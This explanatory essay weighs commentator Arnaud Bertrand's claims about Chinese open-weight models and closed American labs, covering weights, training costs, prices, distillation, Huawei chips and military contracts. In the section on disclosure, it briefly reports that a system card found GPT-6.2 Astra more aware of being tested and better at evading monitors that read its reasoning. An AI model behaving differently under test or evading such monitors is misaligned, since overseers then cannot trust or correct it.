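# Arnaud Bertrand on Chinese open-weight AI and closed American labs

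## Who is Arnaud Bertrand, and what does he say about Chinese and American AI?

Arnaud Bertrand is a French entrepreneur who comments on China and geopolitics on X and the newsletter platform Substack. Since January 2025 he has argued that China handles artificial intelligence better than the United States does. He says Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download, while the leading American laboratories keep theirs private, charge far more for access and treat AI as a tool for national dominance. He took up the subject when DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best. He explained his view at greatest length in April 2026, as DeepSeek was releasing a later model, V4.

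Bertrand made his name with HouseTrip, a website for letting homes to travellers, which he founded with his wife, Junjun Chen, in 2009 or 2010 (accounts differ). When Skift (2012), a travel-industry publication, profiled him at 27, the company had just raised $40 million; the Startups Team (2021), in *Arnaud Bertrand and Junjun Chen*, put its backing at $60 million. The couple later sold HouseTrip to TripAdvisor, settled in Shanghai and started Me&Qi, a website about traditional Chinese medicine that also sells herbal teas. His Substack has "thousands of paid subscribers", according to Reletter's *Arnaud Bertrand*, a newsletter directory entry that also includes his statement that he lived in China for eight years. Readers who call him sympathetic to Beijing can cite his own words. An earlier X biography, preserved in upcarta's *Arnaud Bertrand*, described China as a country "in which I live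 and that I love". Shine's *Life in Shanghai*, a profile from the online arm of the state-owned Shanghai Daily, calls him "an ardent sinophile". He told the paper that he grew up prejudiced against China and recognised the "huge lies" told about it in the West only after meeting his wife and seeing the country. He also said that China offers considerable freedom "if one has the right definition for it", and gave its control of the Covid virus as an example, so his sympathy extends to at least some government policy.

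### Weights, and what a download permits

Much of the disagreement is about who holds a model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of a huge set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they store most of what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

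The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection between their software and the developer's computers, but never possess it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (July 2026) explains that anyone with sufficient hardware can then run the model privately and customise it, and other companies can host it for their own customers. The licence determines how freely they may do so. DeepSeek released R1 and V4 under the MIT licence, which lets users copy, change and sell the work with almost no conditions. Anyone who has downloaded the weights also keeps them if the developer later raises its prices or shuts down.

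Open source is a stricter standard than open weight, because an open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its makers built it. Researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose. Most open-weight releases fall short because their developers keep the training data private. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that people often confuse the two, and that organisations should be careful with models whose origins they cannot examine: "We might not know what's in there". Bertrand calls open-weight models "open source", as do many others, including the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

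Anyone can run a small open-weight model, but few people can run the largest ones themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has, so most people will use such a model on somebody else's machines. American companies also helped start the practice of publishing weights. Meta helped popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight families too, though they reserve their most capable systems for paid services.

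### 2025: DeepSeek and OpenAI

Bertrand's first long statement on the subject was an interview on Breaking Points, a US political talk show, in late January 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell sharply in response to R1. GoTranscript's *DeepSeek's AI Model Challenges U.S. Tech Giants (Full Transcript)* records the conversation, with some errors such as "DeepSea" for DeepSeek. Bertrand said that R1 matched OpenAI's top model on almost all benchmarks, but that "the important bit" was the licence, which let anybody use the model as they pleased. He also said that DeepSeek had trained its previous model for $5.5 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion a year, "so 100 times less". The ratio is actually about 900, and it compares a single training run with a whole company's annual spending.

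Bertrand attributed DeepSeek's success to scarcity. He said American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, had left Chinese developers little choice but to find more efficient methods, while American companies had so much money that they "had it a bit too easy". He also pointed out that DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project, and that Beijing had capped pay in finance less than a year before, he thought partly to steer clever graduates towards technology. He went no further than calling the timing "an interesting coincidence". When the hosts played a clip of Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, saying that DeepSeek had about 50,000 restricted Nvidia chips and could not admit it, Bertrand replied that it was difficult to say one way or the other.

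But he also said that because the release was open source, "you can see what's in the model". The loose use of "open source" matters here because you can't tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on or how many chips were used to train it. He made a better point when he said that DeepSeek had published a detailed technical paper with R1, which researchers could use to try to reproduce the method.

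When a host asked whether there was any legitimate reason to keep AI closed, Bertrand said he saw "more drawbacks with the closed model", because it would leave a very disruptive technology to a small group of billionaires. He conceded that DeepSeek's website censors answers, as Chinese law requires. But he said anyone could download the model and retune it, even to produce anti-China propaganda, while users of OpenAI's models could do nothing about any bias OpenAI had built in.

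In the same period he posted on X, as RnaudBertrand, that people were asking the wrong company how it would make money. Unlike DeepSeek, he argued, OpenAI had to earn a return on half a trillion dollars of data centres, with a product that a competitor now gave away. The post survives as an undated copy on another site, but it refers to "these past few days", which places it within a week or so of R1. In it Bertrand gives a motive for DeepSeek's openness, which he did not do in the interview. He presents openness as a commercial weapon, "probably exactly the point" of DeepSeek's strategy, and compares the company to guerrillas who choose terrain on which the enemy's firepower becomes a burden. In January 2025 he describes a contest between two companies, and he seems to enjoy it.

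After the US vice-president, JD Vance, spoke at the AI summit in Paris in February, Bertrand wrote that the United States saw AI as "a geopolitical tool that it fully intends to weaponize". The political blog Moon of Alabama copied the post into *VP Vance Threatens Europe Over Chinese Open AI Models* (2025). Bertrand has held to that charge ever since, and it fits his wider complaint about how the West views China. In *Are Western media turning China-friendly?*, Bertrand (2025) welcomed figures suggesting that Western outlets were giving up their "China bad" bias, with negative stories on China's economy, technology and environment down from nearly 70% of coverage in 2019 to around 40%.

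### "There is no AI race"

Bertrand sets out his position most fully in *There is no AI race* (Bertrand, 2026), an essay published on 24 April 2026. He takes its method from "seek truth from facts", a Chinese idiom that is nearly two thousand years old and better known today as a Communist Party slogan. Only the opening paragraphs are free on Substack, but on the day of publication Maurizio Borghi copied the full text to a publicly accessible mailing list at the Politecnico di Torino, an Italian university.

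Bertrand begins by complaining that everyone in the AI debate starts from a conclusion, whether that China must lose, that AI will kill everybody or that it will bring abundance, and then looks for facts to fit. He contrasts this with the early internet. People were naive about that too, he says, recalling Bill Clinton's confidence in 2000 that the web would liberalise China, but they shared that naivety and nobody thought of the internet as a contest. Today American policy aims to keep China out. In the longest part of the essay, he attacks American companies, above all Anthropic, for working with the US military and for describing AI as a means to Western supremacy.

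Bertrand does not recommend siding with China, though he writes that readers will by this point expect him to. He says that defaulting to "team China" would be "just the other side of the same mistake", which is to see AI as a contest between civilisations. He compares AI to electricity, arguing that nobody in 1890 should have cheered for whichever country was ahead on electrical transformers. Electricity was going to become part of everyone's life, and the sensible wish was for it to spread widely and work well.

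The essay ends with three conclusions, one of which is that a handful of laboratories manufactured and amplified the idea of a race because their valuations depend on it. If AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) is close, then a laboratory that might reach it first is worth almost any sum. If it is not, Bertrand argues, the same laboratory is a utility with high costs and falling prices. This gives the companies a reason to promote the idea of a race, but it doesn't show that they invented it. Officials in Washington were already treating advanced computing as a field of rivalry with China when they imposed the chip controls in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies had much less political influence then than they have now.

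Bertrand also concludes that the economics of general-purpose technologies "actively punish 'race winners'". He borrows Nvidia head Jensen Huang's description of AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He expects the lower four to become commodities and the lasting fortunes to go to companies that build applications, as they went to General Electric with electricity and to Apple with mobile networks. A country that restricts the spread of AI would then be shrinking its own future market. This argument is about profit, but the people he calls hawks worry mainly about military and political power. A government might accept a poor return on AI if it believed the technology would decide a war.

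That is presumably why he adds his last conclusion, that even on the hawks' own terms the race for AGI has "already been empirically lost". He is arguing in the alternative, as lawyers do, that there is no race, and that if there is one, America has lost it. His evidence is that DeepSeek V4 matches American models on most benchmarks and that export controls failed to prevent this. But even if he is right about V4's results, they show only that China drew level, not that the United States lost. Nor can anyone yet have lost a race to a system that he says has "no chance of happening anytime soon". His evidence could support the weaker claim that no country now has a lead big enough to become permanent, but later results do not settle even that. Scientific American reported in July that, in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but below Anthropic's Claude Fable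 5.

### After April 2026

In *The Pax Silica Con*, published in June, Bertrand (2026) attacks a State Department initiative under which partner countries align their technology supply chains with Washington and shut out China in return for access to American technology. He compares it to the arrangements by which Rome bound its client kings, and argues that it traps America's partners while being presented as a defense against China.

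The dispute most relevant to his argument came a month later. Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, put their names to a letter that asked the US government to leave open-weight AI unrestricted. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Bertrand has made no known statement on the proposals. His April essay suggests he would oppose them, but he would also have to explain why so many of the companies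 he accuses of hoarding AI opposed them too.

Bertrand has written little about Chinese developers other than DeepSeek. In the April essay, he covers Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM in one sentence, placing them all "at or near the frontier". He bases his case about China almost entirely on two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4.

His most recent essay, *What's left for us after AI?* (Bertrand, 2026), from 20 October 2026, is about philosophy. It introduces Western readers to Chinese thinkers who disagree with one another. Among them are Zhao Tingyang, who believes that giving AI human values may be "a suicidal mistake", and Liu Yongmou, who worries more about people becoming like machines than about machines becoming like people. Bertrand says he reads them because China is "increasingly shaping the future of AI", and he asks that they be heard whether or not his readers agree.

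### Praise for China without taking its side

In the same April essay in which he refuses to join "team China", Bertrand writes that China has "an infinitely better posture towards AI than the U.S. does". He reconciles the two by saying that people who applaud V4 are applauding the principle that the technology should belong to everyone, and that the example happens to be Chinese. The two positions are logically consistent, because someone can think a country's approach to AI is better without wanting that country to win.

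Bertrand is less consistent about applying this principle to everyone who follows it. Meta had been publishing Llama's weights since 2023, but his essay mentions the company only once, for opening Llama to American national security agencies, and omits that everyone else could download it too. He goes through the American laboratories' defence contracts one by one but asks no comparable questions about Chinese developers' ties to the Chinese state. The essay also leaves out the concession about censorship that he made on Breaking Points.

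Bertrand also credits China with what DeepSeek, a company, did. He describes DeepSeek's release of V4 as "China seeing AI as a general-purpose technology", and he quotes a DeepSeek researcher's remark that "AGI belongs to everyone". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave Scientific American a commercial explanation. A developer short of chips can release its weights, let outside companies run the model on their hardware, and gain influence it could not afford to buy, while still selling subscriptions and API access. Bertrand's own post of January 2025 is much closer to Chan's explanation than to his later essay. In it, he wrote that DeepSeek's users would build its infrastructure for it, and he admired the strategy. Chinese leaders have since made openness part of their diplomacy, so it is now partly a national matter, but Bertrand's later account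 leaves out the commercial motive he saw in 2025.

Bertrand's "no sides" position is therefore consistent as a preference about how AI should spread. He is much less consistent in how he weighs evidence, because he judges American companies by their contracts and customers, and Chinese companies by their licences.

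## Is he right that American labs are secretive and overpriced?

Bertrand is largely right about secrecy, at least when comparing DeepSeek and OpenAI. He is less reliable on price. DeepSeek undercuts OpenAI, but by less than his figures suggest, and OpenAI's sales have still grown quickly.

### What DeepSeek and the American labs disclose

In the Breaking Points interview transcribed by GoTranscript, Bertrand praised DeepSeek's R1 paper and complained that OpenAI doesn't "disclose much" about its models. DeepSeek's papers are detailed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size (671 billion weights, with 37 billion active at a time), the amount of text it learned from (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments), and the type, number and running time of the chips. For V4, DeepSeek even published the learning rates and layer dimensions. Its researchers also admit in *DeepSeek-V4*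 (2026) that they had trouble keeping the training stable and can't fully explain why their two remedies worked.

But nobody could rebuild either model from these papers, because DeepSeek keeps its training data private. It describes V4's data only as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other "high-quality categories", a description that would fit almost any large language model. In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French institute Ifri, Pajot (2025) says DeepSeek also withheld the algorithm it used to fine-tune R1.

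The leading American labs say much less about how they build their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to give the model's size, hardware, training data or computing budget, citing competition and safety. These companies do publish system cards, which mostly report how a new model behaved in tests. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 report has no section on safety tests. DeepSeek is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to build a model, but OpenAI publishes more about how a model might misbehave, a kind of openness Bertrand doesn't count.

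He also generalizes from DeepSeek to Chinese companies as a whole. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, tabulates what developers have disclosed about their models. The row for DeepSeek's V3 is complete. The row for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss is missing training tokens, number of chips and cost, but the row for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 is also missing tokens and cost, as well as training hours. Chinese companies don't always publish their weights, either. Alibaba kept those of Qwen 3.7 Max private in May 2026, then published those of its next version in July (Willison, *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, 2026).

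### What V3 cost to train

DeepSeek's openness lets readers check the most famous number in Bertrand's case, the $5.5 million he set against OpenAI's $5 billion a year. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. The V3 report states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out wages and the cost of DeepSeek's own data centres. Pajot cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the hardware alone would have cost $1.6 billion. That is the price of the whole fleet of chips, so it doesn't refute DeepSeek's figure, which is the notional rent on part of the fleet for two months.

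The smaller figure is believable for what it covers. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses formulas like this to predict about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations for a model like V3, or 2.5 million hours of chip time. That is close to the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek reported. This check can't detect failed runs or chips that DeepSeek used for something else.

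It is fairer to compare single training runs. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, for comparable or worse results. Nearly all of that difference comes from the design, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights on every token, also about 11 times as many as V3. American developers could copy the design. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has 120 billion weights and activates about 5 billion per token, took 2.1 million GPU hours on somewhat better chips.

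Bertrand attributed DeepSeek's efficiency to shortages of both chips and funding. But DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips: "Money has never been the problem for us."

### What customers pay

Bertrand wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek charged "just 3% of OpenAI's prices". He was comparing R1 with o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model. The list prices at the time, per million tokens, were these:

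| | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 | R1 as a share of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.55 | $15.00 | 3.7% |
| Repeated input | $0.14 | $7.50 | 1.9% |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | 3.7% |

So the 3% figure was about right, but it soon went out of date. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10 for input and $4.40 for output. R1 cost half as much. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't be the only reason for the lower price.

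List prices can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same job. A model that charges half as much per token saves nothing if it uses twice as many. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, instead measures the cost of finishing a task. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones on cost as well as performance. But when CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model it could find, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Across the benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

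By August 2026 DeepSeek had a clearer advantage among small models. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China to open vs closed?* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) cites figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis that put a new version of V4 Flash one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its intelligence index. V4 Flash cost 60% less per task, even though OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%. Luna's customers were therefore paying two and a half times as much for nearly the same quality. If the cut applied evenly, they would have paid more than 12 times as much before it. It was fair to call Luna overpriced, and OpenAI's price cut suggests the company saw the problem.

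### Will free models ruin OpenAI?

In a January 2025 post as RnaudBertrand, Bertrand expected developers to build on DeepSeek's free model until it became a standard. He thought OpenAI could then either match DeepSeek's prices and never earn back what it spent on data centres, or keep making better models that DeepSeek would soon equal. Since then OpenAI has both cut prices and released better models.

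There is good evidence for the pressure on prices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and that businesses were moving routine coding, summaries and customer service to cheaper ones. Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief at Mozilla, told Axios that the cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less, though he isn't neutral, since Mozilla makes open-source software. But the pressure falls on anyone who sells access to a model, including Chinese companies, and Bertrand discusses only its effect on American ones. Fortune (2026) reported that when DeepSeek released V4, shares in two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, fell by more than 9%.

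Bertrand also argues that DeepSeek can grow without building data centres because its users supply the hardware. He pointed out that smaller versions of R1 ran on gaming PCs, but those were Alibaba and Meta models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and they were much weaker than R1. Shao and Graylin argue that most users of open-weight models don't want to run them themselves, because they would need chips, security, monitoring and maintenance. These users pay DeepSeek or a hosting company such as Fireworks to do it. DeepSeek has a centralised business of its own, and in December 2026 it put the revenue from each Huawei chip at about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

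So even if OpenAI loses customers to open-weight models, those models still run in somebody's data centre. Cheaper AI may also increase the demand for data centres. Pajot cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Nvidia lost 17% of its value in the panic over R1, and he notes that it began to recover as investors accepted this idea.

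It is harder to say whether OpenAI can earn back its spending. The $500 billion in Bertrand's post was the announced budget of Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others, so OpenAI was never going to pay all of it, and Bertrand allowed that only a fraction might materialise. OpenAI's latest results give him some support. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

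OpenAI tripled its sales in a year, which it couldn't have done if its product had become obsolete, as Bertrand expected. But it was spending about $2.10 for every dollar it took in, and if sales have really stalled, his doubts about its investment look sensible. It is much less clear that free models are to blame. Pajot cites a report from October 2024, before R1 existed, that OpenAI's own projections implied a loss of $14 billion in 2026. The company already planned to lose a lot of money, though it now seems to be losing it faster.

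### Are models like electricity?

In his April 2026 essay, Bertrand generalized from this contest between two companies. He called it "essentially a law" that technologies like electricity become cheap utilities while the lasting profits go to applications.

His own examples don't fit his argument very well. General Electric sold generators and turbines as well as light bulbs. Amazon, which he lists among the companies that grew rich by building on the internet, makes most of its operating profit from renting out computing infrastructure, a layer he expects to become low-margin. The most obvious exception so far is Nvidia, the chip company whose chief executive is the source of his five-layer cake analogy.

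AI models also differ from electricity, which is the same whoever generates it. Customers can tell a better model from a worse one, and some will pay for the better one. The labs make applications as well as models. OpenAI owns ChatGPT, one of the most popular applications in the world, so it could lose its margin on models and still profit from the application.

The analogy would work better if the best models stopped being scarce. Axios made a similar point about the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations depend on frontier AI staying "scarce, indispensable and lucrative". How long a lab can charge extra for a new model depends on how quickly others catch up.

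### How far behind are the open models?

Bertrand wrote in April that China "has caught up", and that DeepSeek's V4 was competitive with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on most benchmarks. But DeepSeek's own researchers wrote that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, which suggested that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI put the gap at about eight months in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Neither estimate supports Bertrand's claim that China has caught up. DeepSeek had a model to promote, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so the actual gap may be between the two estimates.

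The gap remained in December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The comparison excludes unreleased models. Three months is a real lead, but it gives a lab little time to recover the cost of a frontier model. Raschka's figure therefore supports Bertrand's argument about prices more than his claim that China has drawn level.

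### Did DeepSeek build V4 on Huawei chips?

Bertrand was most struck by V4's hardware. He wrote that the model had "zero dependency" on CUDA, the software through which programmers use Nvidia's chips, and that it ran entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. He concluded from this that China could now produce frontier models on "entirely domestic silicon". But training a model is a separate job from running it and needs far more computing power.

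V4 does run on Huawei chips, but not only on them. DeepSeek's engineers tested one of its main routines on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and the version they published was for Nvidia's CUDA. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) describes the system behind DeepSeek's own services, which works with both makes. Still, his claim has become more plausible since April. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Phoenix adds that the system already serves large numbers of users.

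The evidence on training is much thinner. Fortune reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reported a smaller claim from Huawei, that its chips did part of the training of Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek, which Bertrand praises for its openness, was more secretive about this than it had been with V3, when it named its exact hardware. It did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) noted that nobody outside knew the split.

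In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters, in a story carried by Deccan Herald, that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale to China. The official would not say how the US government got this information. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* adds that the official expected DeepSeek to credit Huawei publicly. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers dismantled servers abroad and shipped the chips to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. Nvidia has an interest in denying the smuggling, since evidence of it would strengthen the case for tighter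 controls on its sales.

Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* blamed the model's late arrival partly on moving its training from Nvidia to Huawei chips, and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. Their account would be consistent with a model trained on both. Huawei chips can certainly be used to train a finished model further. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes adapting the finished V4 Pro to problems such as scheduling and transport on Huawei's Ascend chips. With the standard open-source set-up, the chips did useful work at under 12% of their theoretical capacity, which the team raised to 34%. But the team started with a model DeepSeek had already trained, so its results don't show which chips DeepSeek used to make V4.

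### Did Chinese labs copy American models?

American companies and officials have another explanation for China's progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused DeepSeek of distilling their models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the claims "groundless", according to Analytics Drift, and they remain unresolved. By the time V4 appeared, the US government had made the same accusation in a White House memo and a diplomatic cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Tom's Hardware.

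The most specific accusation came in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, using a platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. Alberto points out in *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* that Kratsios published no evidence. He also argues that Moonshot had little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them, because Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 30 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. He thinks Moonshot more likely distilled Anthropic's older Opus models, in which case Kratsios named the wrong model.

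Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Willison quotes, argues that labs that trained on other people's work without a licence shouldn't forbid others to train on theirs. He adds that distillation is nearly impossible to stop, because it only involves sending a model questions and keeping the answers.

If the distillation allegations are true, they weaken Bertrand's claim that China has caught up. A lab that trains on a rival model's answers still depends on the rival, and its low costs partly reflect research that somebody else paid for. But the allegations would strengthen his argument about profits. If competitors can copy much of a model's ability simply by using it, a closed lab can lose its exclusive hold on the abilities it sells even if it keeps its weights secret. American officials who say that distillation explains China's success are unintentionally giving investors a reason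 to believe Bertrand's argument about profits.

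## Do free Chinese models win China goodwill and influence?

Chinese open-weight models have won many users abroad, and with them some influence over what other people build. There is much less evidence that they have made anyone fonder of China. In his April 2026 essay, Bertrand writes that China is "giving the whole thing away to the world" while American labs "hoard and dominate", but he doesn't use the words "goodwill" or "soft power". Other analysts do discuss soft power, a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction rather than force or payment. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, argue that open models are becoming an important part of soft power for both China and the United States.

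### American labs and the military

Bertrand's main example of dominance is Anthropic, and the company's announcements confirm most of his facts. He says it partnered in November 2024 with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in June 2025, and won a $200 million Pentagon contract a month later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models. But Anthropic described the contract as a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes.

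Anthropic is also open about its aims. Bertrand quotes an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the West to have "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy. Bertrand calls this blackmail, which seems too strong for an offer of benefits, but the offer has political conditions. Amodei says the purpose is defence, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he writes that AI must help democracies "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He adds that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He offers this as evidence of principle, but it also means Anthropic denies its technology to some customers for political reasons, which is roughly what Bertrand accuses it of.

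Bertrand says OpenAI and Google have made similar moves. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024 and later partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on battlefield systems. Google abandoned its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Both companies did make these changes, but Bertrand leaves out some of the limits. OpenAI's new policy still forbade customers to use its tools to develop weapons or harm people, and it said its work with Anduril was for defence against drones. Google said democracies should lead in AI, a position close to Amodei's.

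The leading American labs work for the US military, as Bertrand says, but that doesn't mean they hoard AI, because they also sell it to hundreds of millions of people, many of them abroad. They keep the weights, which lets them refuse customers.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Newspapers praised the company for taking a stand, but Bertrand thinks the stand was worth very little.

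Bertrand is largely right about the weapons. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable. He also wanted human oversight and guardrails, but he didn't oppose such weapons in principle. Bertrand is also right that the surveillance exception doesn't protect foreigners. Amodei supports "lawful foreign intelligence", and says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation.

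But Bertrand is wrong to say that the surveillance exception merely restates American law. Amodei points out that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If the law already prohibited everything the exception covered, Anthropic could have accepted "any lawful use" on that point without allowing any surveillance it wanted to prohibit.

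Bertrand also wonders whether the dispute was "a PR operation". His only evidence is that less than two weeks before the dispute became big news, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the Pentagon used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. The dispute did improve Anthropic's image, but President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon also designated it a "supply-chain risk", according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Amodei had said that no American company had ever received that label. A staged quarrel would have needed Hegseth's cooperation, and it is hard to see what he would have gained.

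### Chinese labs and the Chinese state

Bertrand doesn't examine Chinese companies in this way. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, cites a report that at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models that Bertrand praises, has state investors. Some DeepSeek executives have reportedly faced travel restrictions, which would be odd if the company only wanted to share its technology with the world.

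The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces, which the company disputed. That June an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. Washington has an interest in making such claims and has published little to support them. But an army can download an open-weight model without a contract, so a lack of published contracts is weak evidence that China's army isn't using DeepSeek.

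### How widely do people use Chinese models?

Nobody can count all the users of an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy privately. The best-known figures are download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Downloads are a poor guide to use, though, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, and people may never run a model they download.

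The same brief reports that 63% of the new modified models developers uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025 were Chinese or built on Chinese models. This figure is better evidence of influence over developers than the previous one because making a modified model takes some work, though many of these models probably have few users.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, measures actual use. In one week in June 2026, its four most-used models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, often on price, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

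Evidence from developing countries is mostly anecdotal. Andrew Ng, a prominent American AI researcher, said that people in Africa had adopted Chinese models "far more than American models", according to Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. This is a well-informed impression rather than a count. The evidence of what companies and governments have chosen is firmer. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa, and that Singapore's national AI programme is building its main language model on Alibaba's Qwen.

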